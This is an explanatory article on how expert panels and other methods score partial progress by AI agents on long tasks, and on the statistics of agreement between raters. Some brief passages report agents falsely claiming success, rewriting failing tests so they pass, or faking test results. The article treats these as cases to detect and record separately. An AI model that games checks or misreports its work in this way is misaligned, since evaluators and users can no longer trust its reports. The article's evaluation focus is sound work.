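# Expert panel ratings of how far AI agents get on a task

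## Why partial attempts are scored, and the ways of scoring them

In an expert panel rating, several specialists read the same attempt by an AI agent at a task and separately score how far it got on a graded scale. The evaluator then combines their scores, usually by averaging. An agent here is an AI model, together with the software that runs it, that acts over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Most tests of agents record only whether an attempt passed. Panel ratings are one of several ways to recover the information that a pass/fail score leaves out.

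Suppose three agents each have to turn a folder of sales records into a quarterly report. The job has ten steps, and the last is to check the totals against the company's accounts. Agent A fails to open the folder and stops at step one. Agent B completes four steps and goes wrong at the fifth, where it has to convert currencies. Agent C completes nine steps, but its report fails the final check. A pass/fail rule gives all three a zero, even though A produced nothing and C produced a report that an accountant might be able to fix.

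### The floor effect

When nearly every agent scores zero, a test can no longer distinguish very weak agents from nearly adequate ones. This is called the floor effect, and it is most severe on long tasks. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and fails the task if it gets any step wrong. Its chance of passing a ten-step task is then p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% at p = 0.5, 2.8% at p = 0.7 and 35% at p = 0.9. The average number of steps it completes before its first error is 1.0, 2.3 and 5.9 respectively. An agent that improves from 0.5 to 0.7 therefore completes more than twice as many steps on average, but on a set of twenty such tasks it would still score zero more than half the time. Real steps are not independent, since early mistakes spoil later work and good agents go back to fix them, so these figures are only illustrative.

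Evaluators run into this floor regularly. In *MacAgentBench* (2026), a test of agents on Apple desktop computers, two models of different sizes from the UI-TARS family each completed 1.4% of 140 tasks that span several applications. With partial credit for intermediate results, the larger model scored 12.9% and the smaller 8.9%. Stronger agents also hit the floor when tasks are long. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) has computer tasks that take a person a median of about 1.6 hours. In June 2026 the best configuration, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, finished 20.6% of the tasks and earned 54.8% of the partial credit. None of the models that the paper compared by task length finished any task of more than 163 minutes.

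A zero can also mean different things for different agents. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of research tasks, attempts that scored zero still passed 52% to 66% of their test cases on average, depending on the agent, with the stronger agents near the top of that range.

Moving the pass mark does not solve the problem. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, rescored old runs on forty programming contests under different pass marks. With the contest winner's score as the mark, 89% of the models released by the end of 2025 got zero on every contest. With the median human's score as the mark, the ten best models released after that were statistically tied. Giving partial credit for scores below the median human's did not break the tie, because the leading models had already passed that mark in almost every contest. Partial credit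 for unfinished work helps to rank models only when they often fall short of the pass mark.

When a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, the task is more often at fault than the agent, according to Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents*. Partial credit is also no substitute for the completion rate, which matters more to someone who needs the work done. In *OSWorld 2.0*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 earned slightly more partial credit than Claude Opus 4.7 (49.5% against 48.9%) but finished fewer tasks (13.0% against 18.2%).

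### What there is to score

An attempt is one run of an agent on one task. The same agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so a rating applies only to that attempt, and a claim about the agent must be based on several attempts.

An attempt leaves behind a transcript and a final output. The transcript is the full record of the attempt, including the instruction, the agent's comments, its calls to tools and what the tools returned. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI systems, describes 6,390 attempts at cybersecurity tasks, many with transcripts as long as a novel. The final output is whatever the agent hands over or changes, such as a file, a program or a database entry. Evaluators keep the two apart because an agent can announce success without achieving it. In Anthropic's example, an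 agent reports that it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the reservation exists in the database.

The success criterion is the rule for what counts as done. An agent can meet it despite doing the job poorly, or miss it despite doing the job well. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store, with publication as the main criterion. The agent succeeded, but the published app had a sound switch that did nothing.

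### Six ways of scoring an unfinished attempt

A progress score is any graded score of how far an attempt got, whoever or whatever assigns it. Four of the six methods below produce one. Of the other two, program tests return only a pass or a fail, and comparing two attempts shows only which got further.

| Method | Who judges | What the designers fix in advance | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program tests | A program | The tests and the pass mark | Much work to write, very little per attempt |
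| Milestone checks | A program | Intermediate results and their weights | More to write than a single test, very little per attempt |
| Rubric marked by people | One or more trained people | Criteria, often with weights | Writing, plus human reading time for every attempt |
| Rubric marked by a language model | A language model | Criteria, weights and the instructions to the model | Writing and checking against human marks, then a modest fee per attempt |
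| Holistic panel rating | Two or more experts, separately | The scale and what its points mean | Less to write, the most expert time per attempt |
| Comparison of two attempts | People or a language model | The question and the choice of pairs | Little to write, but the number of pairs grows fast |

Program tests take little effort to run but much more to write. Dong and colleagues cite the original OSWorld team, which spent twice as much effort per task on the checking program as on the task itself. The tests can also be wrong. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, stricter tests rejected 17.7% of the median agent's fixes that had passed the official tests.

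Milestone checks add up intermediate results that a program can verify. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), whose tasks run on a command line, the program gives each of K subtasks a score r between 0 and 1 and a weight w, and the attempt's score is the weighted average:

R = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w_K r_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)

With ten equally weighted checks, agents A, B and C score 0, 0.4 and 0.9. If the final check is worth five times as much as each of the others, B drops to 0.29 and C to 0.64 for the same work. *ClawForge* (2026) uses the same formula to distinguish near misses from early failures. Other designs define progress differently. *RoboChallenge* (2025), which tests robots on physical tasks, deducts half a point for every retry, so a robot can finish a task with a low score or fail at the last step with a high one. The design also affects what a score of zero means. *MacAgentBench*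 includes checks that the agent left existing files alone, and agents that completed no tasks still score slightly above zero.

A rubric is a written list of criteria. It suits work that no program can check, and either people or a language model can do the marking. *Long-Form Tasks*, by Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink, describes an early rubric from the AI Security Institute for written laboratory plans rather than agents' actions. Experts wrote the rubric, which ran from 0 to 10, and a language model applied it. Each level included all the requirements of the levels below, so the marker stopped at the first unmet requirement. Two plans that lacked the same early component could both get 2, even if one of them would otherwise have earned an 8. This brought back the floor effect, so the team added a second score that counted every criterion a plan met.

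A language model in this role is called a language-model judge. In *MKA* (2026), a test of professional tasks, the judge receives the task, the agent's files, the agent's closing message and the weighted criteria, and must return a verdict on each criterion. Such a judge is fast but may be lenient. In Pencharz and colleagues' study of 2024 models, experts re-marked a small set of plans that the judge had passed as workable. They kept closely to the same rubric, but downgraded more than 70% of the plans.

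A holistic rating is one overall judgment of an attempt instead of a sum of scores for its parts. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), two raters scored people's skills in conversation turn by turn against a rubric, then gave each whole conversation a single score from 1 to 4. A holistic scale uses anchors in place of a rubric. These are descriptions or sample attempts that define each point on the scale. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) has an anchored scale for agents' workflows. A 3 means the agent carried out some steps correctly but missed a critical one, and a 4 means it followed the right sequence with minor gaps. Agent C could get either score, depending on how serious the rater considers the failed check.

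That check calls for a panel, since one rater's view should not settle the score. In *StudioBench* (2026), nine trained raters worked in groups of three to judge films made by AI models, without seeing the models' names. Each film's score was the mean of its three raters' scores, which meant collecting 2,313 ratings for 771 films. The raters scored separate qualities such as sound and picture, so the panel's ratings were not holistic.

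A judge can compare two attempts and pick the one that got further, instead of rating each on a scale. This is often easier, but it only ranks the attempts. A ranking of C above B above A doesn't show whether all three failed or whether C came close to succeeding. Fifty attempts make 1,225 possible pairs, so evaluators have to choose which pairs to show.

### Subjective scores, reliability and validity

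A panel rating is subjective because it depends on a person's judgment, but it is not necessarily arbitrary. Most accountants would put C ahead of B, and they might well be right. Automatic scores also depend on human judgment, because somebody has to pick the milestones and the weights beforehand. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a test of agents on PowerPoint tasks, rejected an existing scoring formula that gave zero to an attempt that had visibly made progress. It kept a formula that better matched intuitions about partial completion, which are the kind of judgment a panel gives directly.

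Whether such judgments deserve trust depends on their reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency. For human ratings, its main form is inter-rater reliability, the extent to which other qualified raters would give the same attempts the same scores, or at least put them in the same order. *SPHERE* (2025), a guide to documenting evaluations of human-AI systems, also lists stability over time, which matters if a panel is to rate next year's agents on this year's scale. Validity is whether the score measures what it is meant to measure, here progress on the task. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) treats consistent scoring and a sound link to the thing measured as separate conditions, both necessary.

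Raters can easily agree with one another without measuring how far an agent got. Five raters who scored attempts by the length of the transcript would agree almost perfectly, but they would rank agent B above agent C because B's transcript contains three hundred pages of failed currency conversions. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) gives an example from education, where annotators can agree closely on which pupils are engaged even though their shared definition leaves out the quiet ones. Program tests have the same weakness, since a well-built test gives the same result each time it is run on the same files, but that result may still miss what matters. *Research Update* (2025), from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, therefore paired tests with a manual review of agents' code that also looked for faults such as missing documentation.

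Expertise does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three mental-health experts rated AI responses and agreed poorly with one another, especially on the highest-stakes items. They held different principled views of what an AI system should do in that setting, so more training on the rating scale would probably not have resolved their disagreement.

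The harder problem for progress scores may be defining "how far". It can mean the share of the steps that the agent has done, or how little work remains for someone else. Agent C shows how these can differ. If its total is wrong because of a typing error at step nine, the repair takes a minute. If it misread a column at step two, most of the later work has to be redone. Both cases score 0.9 on milestones that check only whether each stage produced a file. An expert who reads the transcript can tell them apart, which is the best argument for paying one. However, the expert has to estimate the remaining work, and another expert may estimate it differently.

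Examiners have long faced this trade-off. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) describes the standard precautions for marking essays and other written answers: annotated sample answers, training, a qualifying check before a marker starts and monitoring afterwards. Medical schools similarly have examiners score clinical skills by watching a student treat a patient or an actor.

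Few studies so far have asked expert panels to rate partial attempts by software agents, so some of the evidence has to come from robotics, professional work and peer review. This evidence is needed to answer three questions: whether experts who rate the same attempt agree; what they notice that tests, milestones and language-model judges miss; and whether their scores stay steady enough over time to compare one generation of agents with the next.

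## How an expert panel rates an attempt

### What "how far" can mean

Raters who agree on every fact about an attempt can still score it differently if they interpret "how far" differently. The phrase can mean the share of the steps done, the work left for a competent person who takes over, the usefulness of the output as it stands, or the chance that the agent would have succeeded with a little more help.

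In an invented example, a clinic asks an agent to move its appointments to a new database and switch its website over. The agent completes seven of the eight steps on the clinic's list (88%), but its copying program ignores the change to summer time. Every summer appointment now appears an hour early, the website's tests fail, and the agent stops before the switch. A rater who counts completed steps could defend a 9 out of 10, while one who judges usefulness could defend a 0, because a clinic that relied on this database would tell patients the wrong time. Raters could also consider that a one-line hint about summer time would probably have been enough for the agent to finish, or how much work is left, which depends on how quickly a developer finds the fault.

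Raters also need to know whether to score the furthest point the agent reached or the state in which it left things. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a model trained on recordings of robots to estimate progress from video. It reports the highest estimate in an attempt as a score of its own, but gives no separate score for the last estimate, which reflects the final state. In 50 simulated attempts at putting bread into a basket, one control program got 93% of the way on average at its best moment, but only 2% of its attempts were ever completed. A software agent can get a website to work and then break it while trying to improve it. Whether that matters to the person who takes over depends on whether the working version still exists.

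What raters take the rating to mean also changes how much a late step is worth. When Ji and colleagues compare two moments in an attempt, they divide any gain by the progress remaining at the first moment. A rise from 0.8 to 0.9 then counts as one half, and a rise from 0.1 to 0.2 as one ninth. A rater who thinks about the work left adjusts similarly, while a rater who counts steps treats the two gains as equal.

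What a score should measure depends on how it will be used. A buyer cares about usefulness, which is roughly what evaluators judge in the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects. For comparing unfinished attempts, the amount of work left is probably the best default measure, even though raters have to estimate it. It can distinguish between attempts even when none of the outputs is usable, and it doesn't penalise an agent for taking a route the task's designers hadn't thought of.

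### The procedure, and what each step prevents

The organiser first chooses raters who have done this kind of work and have no stake in the result. In *RoboChallenge*, three kinds of people ran the same robot tests. Those who had built the models got better results than the others because they learned where to put the objects so that the robot was likely to succeed. Newcomers' results were erratic. Although these people were running tests rather than rating attempts, a rater who favours one agent has the same temptation and leaves less evidence. The organiser then gives the raters a written brief that explains what "how far" means, what counts as success and how long to spend on each attempt. Without a brief, each expert chooses their own meaning of "how far", and the panel's average mixes answers to different questions.

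Next, the organiser should set the scale and write anchors for its middle as well as its ends. Without anchors, one rater's 5 is another's 7, and an attempt's score depends on who read it. Ji and colleagues gave some of the models they tested pictures of the task's start and finish for the same purpose.

The organiser also has to decide what the raters see. *PPT-Eval* compares only the original PowerPoint file with the agent's version, which treats all ways of doing the task alike. But the output alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated or how close it came to fixing a fault, and raters who see only the transcript may believe an agent that wrongly says it has finished. For most long tasks raters need both, and it is sensible to show them the output first, so that they know what exists before they read the agent's account. They also need a rule for when the output and the transcript conflict.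 Ji and colleagues told general-purpose models that when camera views disagreed, the view with the decisive evidence should prevail. The equivalent rule for software is that a file or a test result outweighs anything the agent wrote about it.

Raters should not know which agent they are scoring, since a rater who expects a famous model to do well may read its mistakes as near misses. In *RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), evaluators scored recordings of robots under a double-blind protocol, and RoboArena, another robot test, also keeps evaluators blind. *RoboChallenge* describes a way to blind the person running the test as well, by having them prepare the scene before the system picks a model at random. The organisers propose this for comparing models but do not yet use it. Blinding is harder with software agents because transcripts often contain the model's name and each model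 has habits of phrasing. Removing the names and mixing the attempts of different agents solves part of the problem.

Before scoring, raters practise on sample attempts and compare their scores with agreed ones. Without this practice, they learn the scale on the first attempts they score, so those scores are the least reliable. The samples should include plenty of half-finished work, which is the hardest to place on the scale. The experts who wrote the rubrics for *PPT-Eval* produced work at several levels of completion to test the rubrics, and a panel could make practice samples the same way.

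The raters then score every attempt separately. If they talk first, later speakers drift towards the first speaker's view, and three scores carry little more information than one. When three raters make errors of similar size, the typical error of their average is 42% smaller than a single rater's if the errors are unrelated, but only 18% smaller if they have a correlation of 0.5.

If two raters' scores differ by more than a threshold the organiser set beforehand, perhaps three points on a ten-point scale, they show each other their evidence before anyone computes an average. Each then scores again in private. Often one of them has opened the wrong file or missed a page of the log, and without this step the mistake would affect the result. The panel should not have to reach agreement, though. Experts with different principles may never converge, as the mental-health raters in *Expert Evaluation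 and the Limits of Human Feedback* did not, and forced agreement usually means that the most senior person's view prevails. The organiser keeps the scores from before and after the discussion. Chen and colleagues add a check from outside the panel by publishing the videos and scores and letting entrants appeal.

Last, the organiser combines the scores. If five raters give 1, 6, 7, 7 and 8, the mean is 5.8, the median is 7, and a trimmed mean that drops the highest and lowest scores is 6.7. With only three raters, this trimmed mean is the same as the median. The median and the trimmed mean reduce the effect of a careless rater, but they also discount a score of 1 from the only rater who noticed that the agent had faked its test results. This is another reason for raters to discuss gaps between their scores before the organiser combines them. The organiser should pick the formula before seeing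 any scores, because picking it afterwards gives them another way to favour an agent.

### Four scales in use

The four scales below all measure partial completion, but only one of them is a panel rating.

| Source | What was scored | Points on the scale | Who or what applied it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Robot attempts | 1 no success, 2 minimal progress, 3 partial completion, 4 near completion, 5 perfect completion | A model that interprets video and text |
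| *PPT-Eval* | PowerPoint files that people made for the purpose | No progress (0), some progress (above 0 and below 0.5), significant progress (from 0.5 to just below 1), perfect completion (1) | Annotators chose the level as they made each file, and an automated rubric then scored it |
| *RoboChallenge* | Robot attempts at 30 tabletop tasks | 10 points divided among stages, minus 0.5 for each retry | The organisers, following a fixed list of stages |
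| Chen and colleagues | Recorded robot attempts at 18 tasks | Final success and completed sub-steps | Three blinded human evaluators, whose scores are averaged |

The five-level scale comes from RoboReward, a model for scoring robot videos, and has the clearest anchors of the four. A 4 means the final state misses a single minor requirement, and a 3 means it violates a major requirement or more than one requirement. The clinic's database would get a 3, no matter how many steps the agent had completed.

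Five levels are too few for some purposes. Ji and colleagues tested RoboReward on 1,800 pairs of moments from recordings, where it had to judge whether the later moment was closer to the goal. It was right 20% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. The paper attributes this to the coarse steps of the scale. Giving both moments a 3 doesn't indicate which is closer to the goal, which would explain a result worse than chance. The test was harsh because the scale was written for judging how an attempt ended, but it still suggests that a panel comparing similar agents needs more than five points, or at least half points.

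*PPT-Eval* used its four levels to check its automated rubrics. For 30 tasks, annotators made two to four files each at chosen levels of completion, and the team checked whether the rubric's score fell in the expected range. It did for all files with no progress and 89% of the perfect ones, but for only 44% of those with some progress and 62% of those with significant progress. Many of the errors came from confusing the two middle levels. Annotators also made mistakes, and one edited the wrong slide but expected full marks. People also find it hard to tell whether an attempt meets "some" or "most" requirements, so a panel needs its most detailed anchors for those two levels.

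*RoboChallenge* avoids vague words by giving points for each stage of a task. For opening a drawer, the robot gets 2 points for reaching the drawer, 3 for turning its gripper towards the handle, 4 for pulling the drawer open and 1 for moving its arm back, which is optional. A robot that opens the drawer after three retries and doesn't move its arm back succeeds with 7.5 points, while one that reaches the handle cleanly but never pulls fails with 5.

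In the published results, one model put a cup on a coaster in seven attempts out of ten and scored 63 out of 100. An average score can hide how progress varied between attempts. At folding a dishcloth, π0.5 succeeded twice in ten attempts and scored 24, while its predecessor π0 never succeeded and scored 32. The newer model must have scored low in most of its failed attempts, while the older one regularly got part of the way. Which model got further depends on whether occasional success is worth more than steady partial progress, so evaluators should publish the score of each attempt along with the average.

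Chen and colleagues come closest to the procedure described above, using separate scores, blinding and a mean. Each control program attempts each task ten times, and the tester sets up every attempt by matching the live camera picture to a stored image. Their raters judge physical sub-steps that anyone can see in a video, whereas rating a database migration takes more expertise and leaves more room for disagreement.

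### Holistic scales and rubrics

A rubric makes raters answer the same questions and shows where an attempt lost marks. It also guards against a polished surface, because a rater who has to check whether the totals match can't be won over by a handsome report. The weighting is open to inspection as well. *PPT-Eval* averages the essential checks to get C and the desirable ones to get N, both between 0 and 1, and combines them like this:

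score = max(0, C − 0.3 × (1 − N))

An attempt with C = 0.6 and N = 0.5 scores 0.45. Poor styling can lower the score by at most 0.3, and good styling can't make up for missing essentials. A holistic rater makes similar trade-offs, but nobody else can see them, and they may change between attempts.

Rubrics take a lot of work. The six experts behind *PPT-Eval* spent about 150 hours on rubrics for 120 tasks, even though language models wrote the first drafts. They found more faults to fix when they checked the results. Rubrics also don't remove judgment. In one case, an attempt lost marks under the rubric for a culturally insensitive emoji, though the annotator had expected a perfect score.

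The case for holistic rating is that a list written in advance can reward the wrong thing. The best evidence comes from clinical skills examinations, where examiners have long used both checklists and global ratings, which are broad judgments of how well the candidate performed. *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise* (Hodges, Regehr and colleagues, 1999) compared medical students, trainee doctors and experienced family doctors as they interviewed actors who played patients. The experienced doctors got the best global ratings and the worst checklist scores, probably because they went straight to the questions that mattered and skipped many on the list.

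Regehr, MacRae and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with experts' global ratings in a practical examination with several stations. The global ratings were more consistent from station to station and better at separating candidates by level of training. Giving the experts a checklist as well did not improve their global ratings. Ilgen, Ma and colleagues (2015) later reviewed 45 studies of simulated clinical work, with results more favorable to checklists. Examiners agreed with one another about equally well under both methods, although global ratings were still more consistent across stations.

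These findings apply only partly to agents. The examiners watched short encounters of a familiar kind, and many global rating forms contain several broad scales, so they are not strictly holistic. A skilled doctor who skips a question usually has a reason, whereas an agent that skips a step may simply have failed to do it. But capable agents also take shortcuts that a checklist does not cover, and this problem will grow as agents improve. Conference review forms, which evaluators have used on papers written by agents, combine the approaches by asking for separate scores and an overall one. For progress on long tasks, a reasonable compromise seems to be a holistic score with a short written reason, plus a few yes-or-no questions about facts, which are most useful for the awkward cases below.

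### Rules for awkward attempts

Raters will disagree about some attempts unless the panel settles the rules beforehand, most obviously when an agent cheats. If an agent rewrites a failing test so that it passes, one rater will give it zero for dishonesty and another will give it credit for the honest work that came before. A workable rule is to score what remains after removing the faked part and to record the cheating separately. The score then still measures progress, and the evaluator can report how often each agent cheats. If the faked part can't be separated from the rest, the attempt has no meaningful progress score and the panel should say so. Developers can also cheat before the attempt by tuning a robot to the public layouts of the objects, so Chen and colleagues run each entry on hidden layouts to catch this.

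When a person helps the agent during an attempt, the panel has to separate the agent's progress from the person's. The simplest rule is to log every intervention, score the state just before the first one, and report any later score separately as assisted work. This works only if people log interventions honestly. In *RoboChallenge*, entrants run their models on their own computers, and the organisers acknowledge that they could not detect a person secretly steering the robot. Chen and colleagues require entrants to release the model and its code before a result counts as verified, which lets others repeat it.

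An agent may also succeed by luck, such as by guessing a password or trying random settings until one works. If the question is how much work remains, raters should still give the result full credit, because no work is left. The panel should account for luck by having the agent make more attempts rather than by lowering the score for this one. Judging reliability from how a single attempt looks can be misleading. In an example from Ji and colleagues, a simulated robot had to hand over a microphone. The control program with the smoothest successful attempts succeeded in only 44% of its 50 attempts, while a program with less efficient successes completed all 50. If the panel is instead estimating the agent's chance of success with a little more help, luck matters, and the raters need to see the transcript.

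Sound work on a wrong plan is the hardest case to rate, because raters admire good work. Suppose the clinic's agent had built an excellent copying program for a database that the clinic doesn't use. The agent might score well if raters counted the steps completed, but if they judged how much work was left, it should get credit only for the parts that a competent person would keep. *PPT-Eval* similarly gives no credit for progress unrelated to the task's goals and deducts marks for needless changes. A plan is wrong only if it couldn't have led to a result that meets the success criterion, so raters must not call it wrong merely because they would have chosen another.

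### An illustrative scale from 0 to 10

The scale below is illustrative and untested. It rates an attempt by how much work is left for a competent person who takes over. If that person would need F hours to do the job from scratch and L hours to finish from where the agent stopped, the score is roughly 10 × (1 − L/F), with a minimum of zero. Raters use the odd numbers for attempts that fall between two anchors.

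| Score | What the agent left behind |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that shortens the job, or a mess that would take as long to clean up as starting again |
| 2 | Useful findings, such as the right files or the cause of a problem, but no working part |
| 4 | A sound plan and some working parts, with more than half of the work still to do |
| 6 | Most parts working, with a serious fault that someone still has to find or several smaller ones |
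| 8 | Everything working except for one contained fault that is easy to find and fix |
| 10 | A finished job that needs no repairs |

Suppose three developers, Ana, Ben and Chloe, use this scale on the clinic's database. They agree the whole job would take ten hours from scratch. Ana thinks correcting the summer times, copying the data again and switching the website over would take two hours, so she gives the attempt an 8. Ben allows an extra hour for finding the fault and gives it a 7. Chloe reads the log and finds that the program also skipped 212 bookings with badly formatted phone numbers. She assumes the clinic's staff would have to re-enter them by hand, so she estimates six hours of work remain in total and gives the attempt a 4.

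Ana's and Chloe's scores are four points apart, so the three developers compare their evidence. Ana had missed the skipped bookings. Chloe had not noticed that the old database was still intact, so a corrected program could copy those bookings too. They score the attempt again in private, and Ana and Ben give it a 7 while Chloe gives it a 6. The mean rises only from 6.3 to 6.7 and the median stays at 7, but the range shrinks from four points to one. The clinic also now knows about 212 bookings that it might otherwise have lost. If the organiser had instead asked whether the clinic could use the database that evening, all three would have scored the attempt close to zero.

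## The statistics of agreement between raters

Ana, Ben and Chloe ended within a point of one another, but that is little evidence of how well they rate. Three people who gave every attempt a 7 would agree even more closely. To measure agreement, an evaluator needs the same people to score several attempts that differ in quality. In this invented example, three raters score five attempts from 0 to 10.

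| Attempt | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |
| D | 6 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| E | 6 | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Mean | 4 | 5 | 6 | 5 |

### Why percentage agreement misleads

The simplest measure is the share of pairs of scores that match exactly. Three raters give three pairs per attempt, or 15 pairs in all, and only three match, so agreement is 20%. That figure suggests the panel is very unreliable, even though all three raters put A last and none put B above C. Exact matching treats scores of 5 and 6 as disagreeing just as much as scores of 1 and 9.

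On very hard tasks, percentage agreement errs in the other direction and makes raters look more consistent than they are. Suppose two raters score 100 attempts and each gives zero to 90 of them. Both give zero to the same 83 attempts and agree that three others made some progress, so they agree on 86%. But two people who each picked ten attempts at random and gave the rest zero would agree on about 82%. The raters agreed on only three of the 17 attempts that at least one of them thought had made progress.

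The psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced a correction for this in 1960, called kappa. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each category, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so κ = (0.86 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.22. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

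Kappa depends heavily on how lopsided the ratings are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes two examiners who judged from eye examinations whether each of 60 animals was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 animals (88%), but kappa was only 0.18 because 52 of those agreements were "yes" and one was "no". When the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to 0.77. Kappa can fall below zero when raters agree often but only on one category, as in a scenario from *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables*.

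Some statisticians therefore prefer measures closer to the raw percentage of agreement. For progress scores, though, a low kappa is usually a more useful warning than the raw percentage, because attempts that nearly all failed immediately give little evidence that the raters can recognise progress. A low kappa doesn't show that the raters would do badly on more varied attempts. Evaluators should publish the counts behind the coefficient so that readers can tell whether it is low because the raters often disagreed or because the attempts varied little.

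### Weighted kappa and Krippendorff's alpha

Plain kappa still counts every mismatch equally. Cohen's weighted kappa, from 1968, gives larger gaps a larger penalty:

κ_w = 1 − (average observed penalty) / (average penalty expected by chance)

The usual penalty is the squared gap between the two scores. For raters 1 and 2, the gaps on the five attempts are 1, 0, 1, 0 and 3, so the average penalty is 11/5 = 2.2. Pairing each of rater 1's scores with each of rater 2's, regardless of attempt, gives 25 pairs with an average penalty of 10.6. Weighted kappa is therefore 1 − 2.2/10.6 = 0.79. It would be 0.62 if the penalty were the unsquared gap, so anyone reporting weighted kappa has to name the penalty they used.

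Weighted kappa compares only two raters at a time, so a common way to handle more is to calculate it for every pair and average the results. *Reliability and Validity of Six Selected Observational Methods for Risk Assessment* does this for people who assess strain in manual work. In the example, the other two pairs get 0.54 and 0.45, and the average of all three pairs is 0.59.

Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of raters in one calculation. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it as

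α = 1 − D_o / D_e

where D_o is the disagreement observed within attempts and D_e is the disagreement expected if scores had nothing to do with the attempts. On a numerical scale both are averages of squared gaps. In the example D_o is 4.4, the average over the 15 pairs of scores for the same attempt. D_e is 10.9, the average over all 105 pairs that the 15 scores can form. Alpha is 0.59.

The definition of a gap depends on the type of scale. For unordered categories, any mismatch counts as 1. The five attempts then get an alpha of only 0.02, because the calculation ignores how close 5 is to 6. For ranks, the gap depends on how many scores lie between the two being compared. In one of Krippendorff's examples, with four observers and some missing ratings, alpha is 0.74 for categories, 0.82 for ranks and 0.85 for numerical scores. Alpha still works when ratings are missing, which is useful for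 expert panels because busy specialists rarely finish every transcript.

### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between attempts. The first step in calculating it is to divide that variance into three parts.

The first part uses each attempt's mean minus the overall mean of 5. The differences are −3, −1, 0, 2 and 2, and their squares add up to 18. Each mean averages three raters' scores, so the sum of squares is 3 × 18 = 54. The raters' means differ from 5 by −1, 0 and 1. Those squares add up to 2, and each rater's mean covers five attempts, so the sum of squares is 5 × 2 = 10. The squared differences of all 15 scores from 5 add up to 76, which leaves a residual of 76 − 54 − 10 = 12. The residual is disagreement that steady differences in severity between raters can't explain, such as rater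 2's high score for E.

Dividing each sum by its degrees of freedom, roughly the number of independent differences that went into it, gives the mean squares.

| Source | Sum of squares | Degrees of freedom | Mean square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 54 | 4 | 13.5 |
| Raters | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Residual | 12 | 8 | 1.5 |

The mean squares are not yet the variances themselves. Even if all five attempts were equally good, their means would differ a little because of the residual, so it has to come off first:

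- variance between attempts = (13.5 − 1.5) / 3 = 4.0
- variance between raters = (5 − 1.5) / 5 = 0.7
- residual variance = 1.5

The ICC for one rater is then 4.0 / (4.0 + 0.7 + 1.5) = 4.0 / 6.2 = 0.65. Averaging three raters' scores divides both error variances by three, so the ICC for the panel's mean is 4.0 / (4.0 + 2.2/3) = 0.85.

Both figures measure absolute agreement, which counts a severe rater's low scores as error. If only the order and spacing of the attempts matter, the variance between raters can be left out, which gives a consistency ICC of 4.0 / 5.5 = 0.73 for a single rater. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both the agreement and consistency ICCs, because a consistency figure clearly above the agreement figure suggests systematic differences between raters.

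The right version of the statistic depends on which raters scored which attempts. If every rater scores every attempt, differences in severity shift all the attempts' means equally and don't affect comparisons between them. If the raters divide the attempts among themselves, differences in severity can reverse the order. For example, if only rater 3 had scored B and only rater 1 had scored C, B would beat C by 6 to 4, although neither rater would have scored B higher than C.

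*Intraclass Correlations* (Shrout and Fleiss, 1979), the standard paper on the subject, sets out six forms of the intraclass correlation (ICC). They differ in whether the same raters score everything, whether differences in severity between raters count as error, and whether the result describes one rater or an average. For one small table of four judges' ratings, the six forms give values from 0.17 to 0.91. Reporting that "the ICC was 0.9" is therefore close to meaningless without naming the form.

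For the five attempts, the 95% confidence interval around the consistency figure of 0.73 runs from 0.21 to 0.96, which is too wide to be very useful. A real study of a panel needs far more than five attempts.

| Coefficient | Best suited to | Value for the five attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted kappa | Two raters and a few ordered levels | 0.59, averaged over three pairs |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any type of scale, missing ratings | 0.59 for numerical scores |
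| ICC, absolute agreement | Numerical scales with roughly equal steps | 0.65 for one rater, 0.85 for the mean of three |

Weighted kappa or the version of alpha for ranks suits a five-level scale from "no success" to "perfect completion", because the steps may not be equal. On a 0 to 10 scale based on the hours of work left, a point means about the same anywhere on the scale, so the ICC is the natural choice. The ICC is also the only one of the three that directly shows how much a larger panel would improve reliability.

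### The falling return from each added rater

Charles Spearman and William Brown separately published the formula for this in 1910. If one rater has a reliability of r, the mean of m similar raters has a reliability of

r_m = m × r / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

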